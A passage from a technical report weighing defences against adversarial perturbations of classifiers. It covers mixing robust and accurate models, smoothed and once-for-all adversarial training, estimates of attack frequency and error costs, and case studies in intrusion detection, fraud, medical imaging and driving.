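Let g_i(x) be the probability that the accurate, undefended model gives to class i, and h_i(x) the probability that the robust model gives to it. The mixture returns the class with the highest value of

(1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x).

The weight α runs from 0, which is the accurate model alone, to 1, which is the robust model alone.

In an example with two classes, cat and dog, the robust model has weight α = 0.6. An attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the accurate model gives "dog" 99%, while the robust model still gives "cat" 90%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.544. On an unaltered picture of another cat, the accurate model gives "cat" 99%, but the robust model wrongly gives "dog" 60%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.636. It classifies both pictures correctly because "cat" gets more than half the probability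 each time.

Both answers are right because the robust model has a large lead for its top class when it is correct and a small one when it is wrong. At worst, an attacker makes the accurate model give 100% to a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's score in the mixture. The robust model offsets this by α times its lead. The mixture therefore always returns the robust model's answer if that lead is at least (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 at α = 0.6 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. Below α = 0.5 there is no guarantee, because the required lead is more than 1 and no lead can be that large. Raising α protects more attacked pictures but lets the accurate model correct fewer of the robust model's mistakes. At α = 0.9, for example, the second cat gets only 0.459 for "cat", so the mixture returns "dog".

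Bai and colleagues tried this with two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At α = 0 the mixture had 95.28% clean accuracy and 0.10% under 20-step PGD, and at α = 1 it had 83.53% and 44.17%. Near α = 0.5, accuracy under attack jumped from almost zero to more than 30%, and further increases in α lowered clean accuracy only gradually. The robust network's average lead was 0.77 on attacked pictures it got right and 0.43 on clean pictures it got wrong. The undefended network had its largest average lead, 0.998, on attacked pictures it got wrong.

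With a larger robust network, a fixed weight that gave 90% clean accuracy gave 52.6% accuracy under PGD. At the same clean accuracy, choosing randomly between the same two models could reach at most 43% accuracy under attack, even if no attack changed any of the robust model's correct answers.

### A separate weight for each input

The best weight depends on the picture. The accurate model is better for clean pictures, and the robust model is better for perturbations aimed at the accurate one. Perturbations aimed only at the robust model do little harm to the accurate model. Bai and colleagues prove that if no perturbed picture is within ε of two classes, some rule for setting α makes the mixture right whenever either model is right. The proof assumes knowledge of the correct label, so it doesn't show how to find the rule in practice.

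A third, smaller network, called the mixing network, approximates the rule. It takes internal features from both models and outputs α. Training adjusts only this network. The gain over a fixed weight is modest. At 90% clean accuracy, the best version raised accuracy under PGD from 52.6% to 55.7%.

The mixing network is also a new target, because an attacker who can push α down puts the accurate but fragile model in charge. Its design comes from a detector of adversarial inputs, and earlier researchers had cut that detector's success rate to nearly zero by attacking it and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the mixing network on increasingly strong attacks. These are their results on CIFAR-100:

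| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD without access to the mixing network | PGD with access | AutoAttack aimed at the mixing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without access | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.78% |
| PGD with access | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.17% |
| AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.80% |

The protection works well mainly against attacks like those used in training. The robust model alone scores 69.17% on clean inputs and 36.98% under AutoAttack, so even the best mixture is 4.2 points less accurate under attack, though it is 11.7 points more accurate on clean inputs. If all errors count equally, the mixture is the better choice unless more than about 74% of inputs are attacks.

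A developer can limit the damage by restricting α. Bai and colleagues kept α between 0.96 and 1 in their strongest CIFAR-10 system, so even an attacker who fully controls the mixing network can't reduce the robust model's weight below 96%. That system is the ensemble in the RobustBench table near the start of this report.

### Changing the confidence instead of the weight

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the mixing network and goes back to a fixed α. It changes the two models' probabilities before averaging them.

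The accurate model's confidence is useless as a warning, because it is highest when an attack has succeeded. MixedNUTS therefore ignores it and assigns that model's top class a probability of 100%. For the robust model, it rescales the class scores to a standard range, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power. This widens large leads and narrows small ones without changing the top class. For example, if only two classes matter and the power is 3, scores of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, and the top class's lead in probability grows from 46 percentage points to 99.8. With scores of 0.5 and 0.3, cubing cuts the lead from 10 points to 5.

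This helps because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues confirmed the pattern in published models with various designs and training methods, on both clean and attacked pictures. Widening this difference in confidence makes it easier to find a weight at which the accurate model corrects the robust model's low-confidence mistakes without overturning its confident correct answers. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, the transformation raised a plain mixture's accuracy from 77.6% to 82.8% on clean pictures and from 39.9% to 41.6% under attack.

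Neither model needs retraining. The developer attacks the robust model once on about 1,000 pictures and records its scores. A search then tries 512 settings of the transformation. For each setting, it sets α so that a chosen fraction β of the robust model's correct answers under attack keep a sufficient lead. It then selects the setting that leaves the fewest confident mistakes on clean pictures. For CIFAR-10, with β at 98.5%, the expected accuracy under attack is about 70.0%, which is 98.5% of the robust model's 71.07%, and the measured accuracy was 69.71%.

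The table lists each option's clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, and the range of attack shares over which the mixture is the best of the three.

| Dataset | Undefended | MixedNUTS | Robust model | Mixture best (k = 1) | Mixture best (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 4.5% to 59% | 0.5% to 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 17% to 90% | 1.9% to 47% |
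| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 7.4% to 71% | 0.8% to 19% |

These ranges are wide because the mixture keeps nearly all of the robust model's accuracy under attack. They also depend on which models the mixture is compared with. On CIFAR-10, replacing the other two options with the best undefended model on Bunzel's list and RobustBench's top entry narrows the range to 5.8–27%. But the developer could build a new mixture from those two models.

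### Attacking the vote during training

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing also combine well, and the combination needs only one network. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* adds adversarial perturbations to that training. For each training picture, the method draws one to eight noise patterns and uses PGD to find a perturbation that lowers the average probability of the correct class across the noisy copies. It then adds the same noise patterns to the perturbed picture and trains the network on the results with the correct label.

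The attack has to target the average probability of the correct class, not the average loss. Suppose the network gives the correct class 90% on one noisy copy of an input and 0.1% on another. Reducing the 0.1% to 0.001% raises the average loss a lot, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. But the network already had that copy wrong, so the vote doesn't change. An attack on the average probability gains almost nothing from this reduction, so it has to lower the probability on the copy the network still gets right. Cohen and colleagues had tried attacking the average loss and found it ineffective.

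On ImageNet, with the same network design and certification procedure, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Each figure is the best result at that radius, rather than one model's result across all radii, so a developer still has to check clean accuracy. If 10% of inputs are attacks of size 0.5 and all errors count equally, a 7-point gain in certified accuracy justifies losing at most about 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

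With eight noise patterns, each attack step during training takes about eight times the computation of a step in ordinary adversarial training, but prediction takes no longer than for any other smoothed network of that size. Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser certifies more ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, but its votes take far longer to compute. Smoothing a network after ordinary adversarial training doesn't work as well, because that training prepares the network for single pictures rather than for the vote.

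### A setting the operator can change

Attack frequency may change after deployment. An ordinary adversarially trained model can't respond, because the developer fixes the weight λ in its training loss,

(1 − λ) · L_clean + λ · L_adversarial,

before training starts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, make λ an input to the network. They draw a value of λ at random for each training picture, use it in the loss and also supply it to the network, where small added layers convert it into a scale and a shift for each internal feature. After training, the operator can choose any λ from 0 to 1, including values that never came up in training.

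The method failed at first because clean and adversarial images produce internal features with different averages and spreads. With a single set of normalization statistics, changing λ from 0.1 to 1 had almost no effect on a network that classified photos of house numbers. Wang and colleagues fixed this by keeping one set for λ = 0 and another for all other values. The same network then reached 94.43% clean and 62.16% adversarial accuracy at its most robust setting, and 97.07% and 37.32% at the setting with the highest clean accuracy. The added layers increased computation by about 1.7% in a version of the method that can also shrink the network to run faster.

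If all errors count equally, the most robust setting has higher overall accuracy than the most accurate one when more than 9.6% of inputs are attacks. Suppose attacks usually make up 2% of inputs but rise to 30% during a campaign. Using the accurate setting in quiet periods gives 95.9% overall accuracy, compared with 93.8% for the robust setting. Switching to the robust setting during the campaign gives 84.7%, compared with 79.1% for the accurate setting. These figures are probably optimistic for both settings, since Wang and colleagues tested with PGD and similar attacks but not with AutoAttack.

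The operator also has to notice the campaign in time. An attacker who can tell which setting is in use may stop and restart in response, as in Samsinger and colleagues' game.

Mixtures offer similar control, since the operator of a fixed mixture can change α directly. With MixedNUTS, the operator can also repeat the search with a different β, which takes less than ten seconds on a laptop because the search reuses the recorded attack. An operator who needs only two settings can store an undefended model and a robust one and switch between them, without any special training.

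### When the extra model is worth running

A mixture has to run two models on every input. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 267.2 million for its robust model alone, and takes 25% more computation. The increase is that small only because the robust model is so large. On ImageNet, where the two models are about the same size, the computation doubles.

The mixture is also harder to test. Because MixedNUTS assigns 100% confidence to the accurate model's top class, a tiny change to the picture usually leaves that output the same, so its gradient doesn't show an attack how to change the picture. Bai and colleagues had to build a smooth stand-in for the mixture and compute attacks against that. When their attack on CIFAR-100 followed the gradient through the transformed confidences, measured accuracy was 42.97%. When it bypassed most of the transformation, accuracy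 fell to 41.80%. The difference is small, and a second attack design gave nearly the same result, but a developer who builds a new mixture has to repeat this work.

The computation used for a mixture could instead go to a single larger network. Bai and colleagues used TRADES to train a network as large as a mixture, but it did no better than the smaller TRADES network. They suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so it might still do better with better tuning.

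The mixture helps most when the robust model loses a lot of clean accuracy. If 30% of CIFAR-100 inputs are attacks and all errors count equally, MixedNUTS classifies 70.7% of all inputs correctly, compared with 65.5% for the robust model and 64.0% for the undefended one. On CIFAR-10 with 10% attacks, it gets 92.6% right and the robust model 91.1%, a difference of about 16,000 errors per million inputs. Whether that justifies the extra computation depends on how serious an error is. With only 1% attacks, the undefended model alone gets 97.5% right and the mixture 94.9%, so adding the robust model increases both computation and errors.

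A smoothed classifier is a poor choice for the robust half of a mixture. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, derive the certified radius of such a mixture:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(α·p_A) − Φ⁻¹(α·p_B + 1 − α)).

In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, where "cat" had 90% of the votes and "dog" 6%, the radius was 0.71. Mixing in an undefended model with α = 0.9 reduces it to 0.47. The mixture gains clean accuracy, but a developer can also gain it by using less noise. When Bai and colleagues compared the two at equal clean accuracy, the plain smoothed model with less noise certified more pictures than the mixture. They suggest that smoothed models under strong attack are often right by only a narrow margin, which the accurate model can easily overturn.

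## Estimating attack frequency, error costs and real robustness for an application

Developers can measure clean accuracy on their own data. The attack share, the cost ratio and the accuracy under a realistic attack are harder to estimate, and an error in any of them can change the choice of defence.

### Who can attack, and why would they?

An attacker must be able to influence the model's inputs, so the developer can start by listing the people who submit inputs or could alter them before they reach the model. The list is short for a model that sorts a company's own warehouse photographs, but for a fraud filter it includes everyone with a payment card. Someone on the list will attack the model only if they have a reason to and no easier way to get the same result.

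Raff and colleagues rated three types of attack by how much the attacker knows. In their terms, a grey-box attacker knows some but not all details of the model.

| Type of attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: altering the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion: extracting the model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
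| Evasion: altering an input to a finished model | Realistic, low attack share | Realistic, medium attack share | Impractical, attack share near zero |

The ratings are judgements. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the victim is negligent, "impractical" ones require too much information to be worth the effort, and "solvable" ones have a good remedy other than a robust model. The defences in this report address only the evasion row.

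The white-box column's optimism may be justified. Raff and colleagues argue that anyone with that much access usually has easier options, such as altering a patient's record instead of secretly altering the hospital's scans. They make an exception for companies whose model has already been stolen and for companies that ship the model to customers. For example, outsiders took apart the antivirus product Cylance and found strings of text that, when added to malware, made its model treat the file as harmless. In such cases, Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies.

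### Attacks outside laboratories

Raff and colleagues also examined eight supposedly real-world cases. Criminals stole money in only one of them. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million. A defence against small perturbations wouldn't have stopped them. Six of the other cases were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders reported, and in the last one Microsoft was accused by Google of copying Google's search results.

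*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that much cruder attacks are more likely and just as hard to defend against. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker might make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best.

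This evidence affects which accuracies belong in the break-even formula, since weaker attacks can raise the break-even share, as the single-step attack did earlier. In one set of realistic tests that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time, while those with full knowledge succeeded every time. The evidence doesn't show that attacks are rare, since a successful attack may go unnoticed and attackers don't need gradients.

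The threat may also grow. Raff and colleagues expect that as companies fix their ordinary security weaknesses, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Estimating the attack share from audits and logs

Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions by having experts label the inputs carefully. If the audited error rate is e, the cost model from earlier gives

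e = (1 − p)(1 − a) + p(1 − r), so p = (e − (1 − a))/(a − r).

Suppose that a model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and always wrong under attack. An audited error rate of 5.5% then implies that about 0.5% of inputs are attacks. This estimate is better treated as an upper bound, because some of the extra errors may come from ordinary inputs that have become harder since the developer measured clean accuracy.

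Audits of this kind can't detect very rare attacks, because even with 10,000 audited predictions, chance alone can move a 5% error rate by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. The audit is more informative if experts can recognize an attack directly, as when a cardholder confirms that a payment was fraudulent. If they check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, the attack share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

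Logs can help identify attackers while they are still experimenting. Many nearly identical inputs from one account may mean someone is searching for a perturbation. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation customer who seems to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which include French.

Without data, the developer can estimate a range for the attack share p. If the break-even share lies outside the range, the choice is clear. If it lies inside, the developer only needs the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities, because expected cost rises linearly with p. For example, if there is a 90% chance that attacks make up 0.1% of inputs and a 10% chance that a campaign raises them to 5%, the average is 0.59%. The adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 breaks even at 0.39% when the cost ratio is 10, so it is worth using even though the most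 likely attack share is 0.1%.

### Estimating the cost ratio

A detector makes two kinds of ordinary error: false alarms and misses. Attackers usually want a miss. If a false alarm costs c_f, a miss costs c_m and a fraction f of ordinary errors are false alarms, the cost ratio is

k = c_m / (f · c_f + (1 − f) · c_m).

Suppose a false alarm costs $5 and a miss costs $500. Then k, the cost of a miss caused by an attack divided by the average cost of an ordinary error, is about 9 if 90% of ordinary errors are false alarms and about 50 if 99% are. When one ordinary error in ten is a miss, k can't exceed 10, however expensive misses are, unless deliberate misses do more harm than accidental ones. They may well do more harm, as in Raff and colleagues' example of the fraudster who moves a loan out of the lender's reach.

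Strictly, f should describe the extra errors the defence causes, not those the model already makes. A defence that mostly adds false alarms does less harm than one that mostly adds misses, even if both lower clean accuracy by the same amount.

### Why adversarial accuracy is an upper estimate

A badly tuned attack can make a weak defence look robust. AutoAttack reduces this problem by running four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different measures of error. Another looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The last, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. It needs only the model's outputs, so it can succeed even when a defence makes gradients useless.

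However, AutoAttack always runs the same way, so it ignores how a particular defence works. An adaptive attacker studies the whole system, computes gradients through every part, and replaces any step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) adds that testers should also try attacks that never use the defence's own gradients, because a model can resist direct attacks and still fail against perturbations computed on a substitute model.

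Fenaux and colleagues found that tests using only undefended substitute models can understate the accuracy lost to an attack by a factor of up to 3.73, especially when the target has a defence.

Randomized defences need repeated runs, both to attack them and to score them, as the later tests of the purifier DiffPure showed. Averaging the gradient over 16 runs cuts its noise to a quarter. Mahmood and colleagues note that the clean accuracy of one randomized defence can change by a few points between runs of the same test.

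DiffPure's adversarial accuracy fell by 25 points in the later tests, so a reported figure could realistically be 20 points too high. The table shows how much such an error would matter for three results from earlier sections.

| Adversarial training result | Break-even as reported (k = 1) | If accuracy is 20 points lower (k = 1) | As reported (k = 10) | 20 points lower (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
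| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 5.2% | 0.39% | 0.55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 15.7% | 26.2% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Average published model, CIFAR-100 | 35% | 59% | 5.2% | 12.6% |

The break-even number of attacks per clean input grows by a factor of Δr/(Δr − 20). That factor is 1.4 for the WideResNet, which gains 68 points, and 2.7 for the average CIFAR-100 model, which gains 32. A developer should therefore be most suspicious of the reported accuracy when the reported gain is small.

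### Nine defences against an attacker who can only send queries

Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against an attacker who can't see the model but has some or all of the training pictures. The attacker records the defended system's answers to these pictures, trains a substitute model on those answers and computes perturbations against the substitute. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation limit was 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The table gives the change in accuracy under attack compared with an undefended network.

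| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | Several networks with secret transformations must agree | Up to +66.7 points | Up to +80.9 points |
| The Odds are Odd | Flags inputs whose class scores react oddly to noise | +19.3 on average | +2.3 on average |
| BaRT | Applies a random series of transformations | +12 or more against the strongest attacker, often none otherwise | Better against most attackers |
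| Feature distillation | Modified JPEG compression | +13.8 at best | Worse |
| ComDefend | Compresses and rebuilds with an autoencoder | About the same | +8.8 on average |
| Error-correcting codes | Gives each class a codeword | Mostly worse | +6.8 on average |
| Distribution classifier | Classifies the outputs from many random resizings | Little change | Little change |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ | Slightly worse | About the same |
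| k-winner-take-all | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | The same or slightly worse | The same or slightly worse |

On each dataset, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points of accuracy against every attack, and every defence that gained more also lost clean accuracy. BUZz-8 lost 17.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.8 on Fashion-MNIST. BaRT lost more than 40 points on CIFAR-10 with ten transformations, and 15 to 21 on Fashion-MNIST with six to eight. Some weak defences changed clean accuracy only slightly. It rose with ensemble diversity and fell with k-winner-take-all, partly because of a difference in software.

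If all errors count equally, BUZz-8 at its best breaks even on CIFAR-10 only when about 20% of inputs are attacks. Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from refusals, since BUZz rejects inputs on which its networks disagree, so it would look better where a person can easily review those inputs. Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because developers can add it to almost any of the nine defenses. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests with a similar attacker, defended CIFAR-10 models, most of them adversarially trained, broke even at about 10%.

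The attacker did much better when able to query the defended system. On Fashion-MNIST, training the substitute on the system's answers instead of the original labels raised the attack's success rate by at least 20 points against seven of the nine defences. Limiting queries is therefore a useful defence in itself, and it doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

### Tests on network traffic

An intrusion detection system looks for attacks in records of network connections. *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* (Awad, Zakaria and Hassan, 2025) compared four defences on the same detector, a small neural network that sorts connections into 15 classes. The defences were adversarial training, a denoising autoencoder, label smoothing and Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to the training data but takes no vote afterwards. The undefended detector had 98.11% clean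 accuracy. The table gives the detector's accuracy under six attacks, with and without each defence.

| Defence | One gradient step | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 45% | 46% | 53% | 81% | 36% |
| Adversarial training | 80.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian augmentation | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.7% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 77.4% |
| Label smoothing | 83.7% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
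| Denoising autoencoder | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

BIM is PGD without the random start, DeepFool and C&W look for small perturbations that suffice, and JSMA alters the most influential features.

These results don't justify choosing label smoothing over adversarial training. Awad and colleagues computed the attacks on a substitute network and didn't adapt them to each defence. PGD could move each feature by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large change, yet the undefended detector got 46% right, so the perturbations probably transferred poorly. The adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation also used smoothed labels, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the methods.

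The main text doesn't report clean accuracy for each defence, but the formula gives the largest drop in clean accuracy at which a defence is still worth using. The average gain is 27 to 30 points. If 1% of connections are attacks and all errors count equally, the limit is about 0.3 points. At a cost ratio of 10, it is about 3 points.

A simpler detector may need less defending. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested about 2,200 configurations and found that attacks succeeded more often as networks got deeper and as the number of input features grew beyond 30. They report that a small network with few features resists attacks better than deeper, adversarially trained ones. In their clean tests, a network with one hidden layer and 30 features scored 99.94%, almost as high as the 99.98% scored by one with five hidden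 layers and 123 features.

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) applied smoothing to two 8-billion-parameter language models that read a text description of each connection. The method adds noise only to features that the sender controls, such as the port and packet sizes, so the certificate covers only changes to those features.

Training on two noisy copies of each example raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100% on two datasets. On a third dataset, two copies gave only 4% and 10%, but four copies gave 76% and 69%.

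On one dataset, a model trained with noise only on the sender's features had a certified accuracy of 76% with noise on those features and 4% with noise on every feature. A model trained with noise on every feature reached 57%, so the choice of which features receive noise mattered less than the first two figures suggest.

A radius of 0.05 also does not cover an attacker who can change 14 features by 0.05 each. That requires a radius of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. At that radius, the two models certified 69% and 55% of connections on the same dataset.

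Each certificate takes 220 runs of the language model, or roughly 8 to 15 seconds per connection on a workstation graphics card, judging by Li's total running times. Smoothing lowered one model's clean accuracy only from about 84% to 82%, but 84% was already low. The small networks of elShehaby and Matrawy scored above 99% on a corrected version of the dataset Li used, although the figures aren't directly comparable because Li weights every class equally.

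### Four applications

The next table lists requirements for four applications. Its values are all assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works, and a developer should replace them with local data.

| Assumption | Intrusion detection | Payment fraud | Medical images | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack share | 0.01% of connections | 0.05% of payments | 0.01% of scans | 0.0001% of frames |
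| Likely perturbations | Large, in features the sender controls | Any change the fraudster can afford | Tiny, in any pixel | Large and local, such as a sticker |
| Cost ratio | 50 | 20 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Delay allowed | Milliseconds | A tenth of a second | Hours | Hundredths of a second |
| Can the user retrain the model? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For network intrusion detection, Li's smoothed language models are too slow, except for connections that an analyst is already investigating. Adversarial training adds no delay. Assume that it loses 0.5 points of clean accuracy and gains 28 points under attack, close to Awad and colleagues' average. In a million connections that include 100 attacks, it would cause about 5,000 extra ordinary errors and stop 28 attacks. If each attack counts as 50 ordinary errors, stopping those 28 offsets only 1,400 of the extra errors, so a small network with few features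 and no further defence is the better choice.

An attack share above 0.036% would reverse this result. That threshold is less than four times the assumed share, so an audit is worth paying for. The result also assumes that every false alarm costs the same. If analysts can barely keep up already, 5,000 more alarms could make them miss real intrusions, which strengthens the case against the defence. Keeping the detector inside the network also helps, because outsiders then can't query it.

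In payment-fraud screening, norm limits describe attacks poorly because a fraudster can change the amount, shop and time of a purchase as much as the fraud allows. A defence should therefore train on changes that fraudsters actually make. Suppose such training lowers clean accuracy by 0.5 points and raises adversarial accuracy by 30. In a million payments that include 500 disguised frauds, it would stop 150 more frauds, which is worth as much as avoiding 3,000 ordinary errors, but it would add about 5,000 ordinary errors.

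The cost ratio could easily reverse this choice, because the training is worthwhile once k exceeds 33. Raff and colleagues list banks among the organizations that should take robust models most seriously, since successful attacks on them are so profitable. But a bank can reduce the attack share. If a code sent to the cardholder's phone stops 80% of disguised frauds, the training would be worthwhile only once k exceeded 167. To limit the inconvenience to honest customers, the bank could ask for the code only when a payment looks risky and send the largest payments to a human reviewer.

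Joel and colleagues compared adversarial training with a detector that removes suspicious medical scans. Half of the scans in each test were adversarial, with changes of up to 0.004 per pixel.

| Scan | Undefended | Adversarial training | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.58% | 75.76% | 75.63% | 77.59% |
| Mammogram | 50.18% | 66.61% | 76.43% | 70.36% |
| Brain MRI | 50.00% | 87.88% | 74.07% | 79.99% |

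An attack shouldn't raise a model's accuracy, so the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy should be at least as high as its average in this table. The undefended model scored 75.4% on clean CT scans, so adversarial training therefore lost no accuracy there. It lost at most 4.5 points on MRI and 9.8 on mammograms. At a cost ratio of 2, adversarial training breaks even at an attack share of no more than 2.7% for MRI and 10.3% for mammograms. The cost ratio is low because a missed cancer harms the patient equally whether or not someone caused the error on purpose.

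The detector's scores are not directly comparable because they leave out the adversarial scans it removed, which a radiologist would have to read. If it was as accurate in this test as against PGD, the MRI figures imply that it also removed about a fifth of the clean scans. When attacks are rare, almost all the scans it sends to a radiologist would be clean.

If 0.01% of images are attacked, a hospital that buys its software should leave the model undefended and have each scanner digitally sign its images. The signature reveals any later change to an image and doesn't affect clean accuracy. A supplier that can retrain a CT model should still consider adversarial training if its own tests confirm that clean accuracy doesn't fall.

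The hospital's choice would reverse if the attack share were several hundred times higher. That could happen at an online service that accepts scans from clinics with a financial interest in the diagnosis. If the service couldn't retrain its model, a purifier would suit it, since a delay of seconds doesn't matter. Light smoothing (σ = 0.25) would be less suitable, because it can't certify predictions against changes of 0.004 in every pixel.

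A car's perception system has no time to purify a frame or take a vote over a hundred copies of it, which leaves adversarial training. In VanillaBench, adversarial training lowers the average ImageNet model's clean accuracy by 8.52 points and raises its accuracy under attack by 46.69 points. In a billion frames, 1,000 would be attacks. The defence would correct 467 of them, equivalent to avoiding 467,000 ordinary errors, but would add about 85 million errors on clean frames. This calculation still overstates the benefit, because the training covers small changes to every pixel, whereas a sticker makes large changes to a few.

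The attack share or the cost ratio would have to be about 180 times higher to reverse the choice. A better training method is more likely to change it, since a robust model would be worth using if it lost less than 0.05 points of clean accuracy. Counting single frames also misses part of the danger, because a sticker on a sign can fool a car in every frame as the car approaches, and then fool the next car. Comparing the camera's reading with a map or another sensor addresses this danger without lowering the classifier's clean accuracy.
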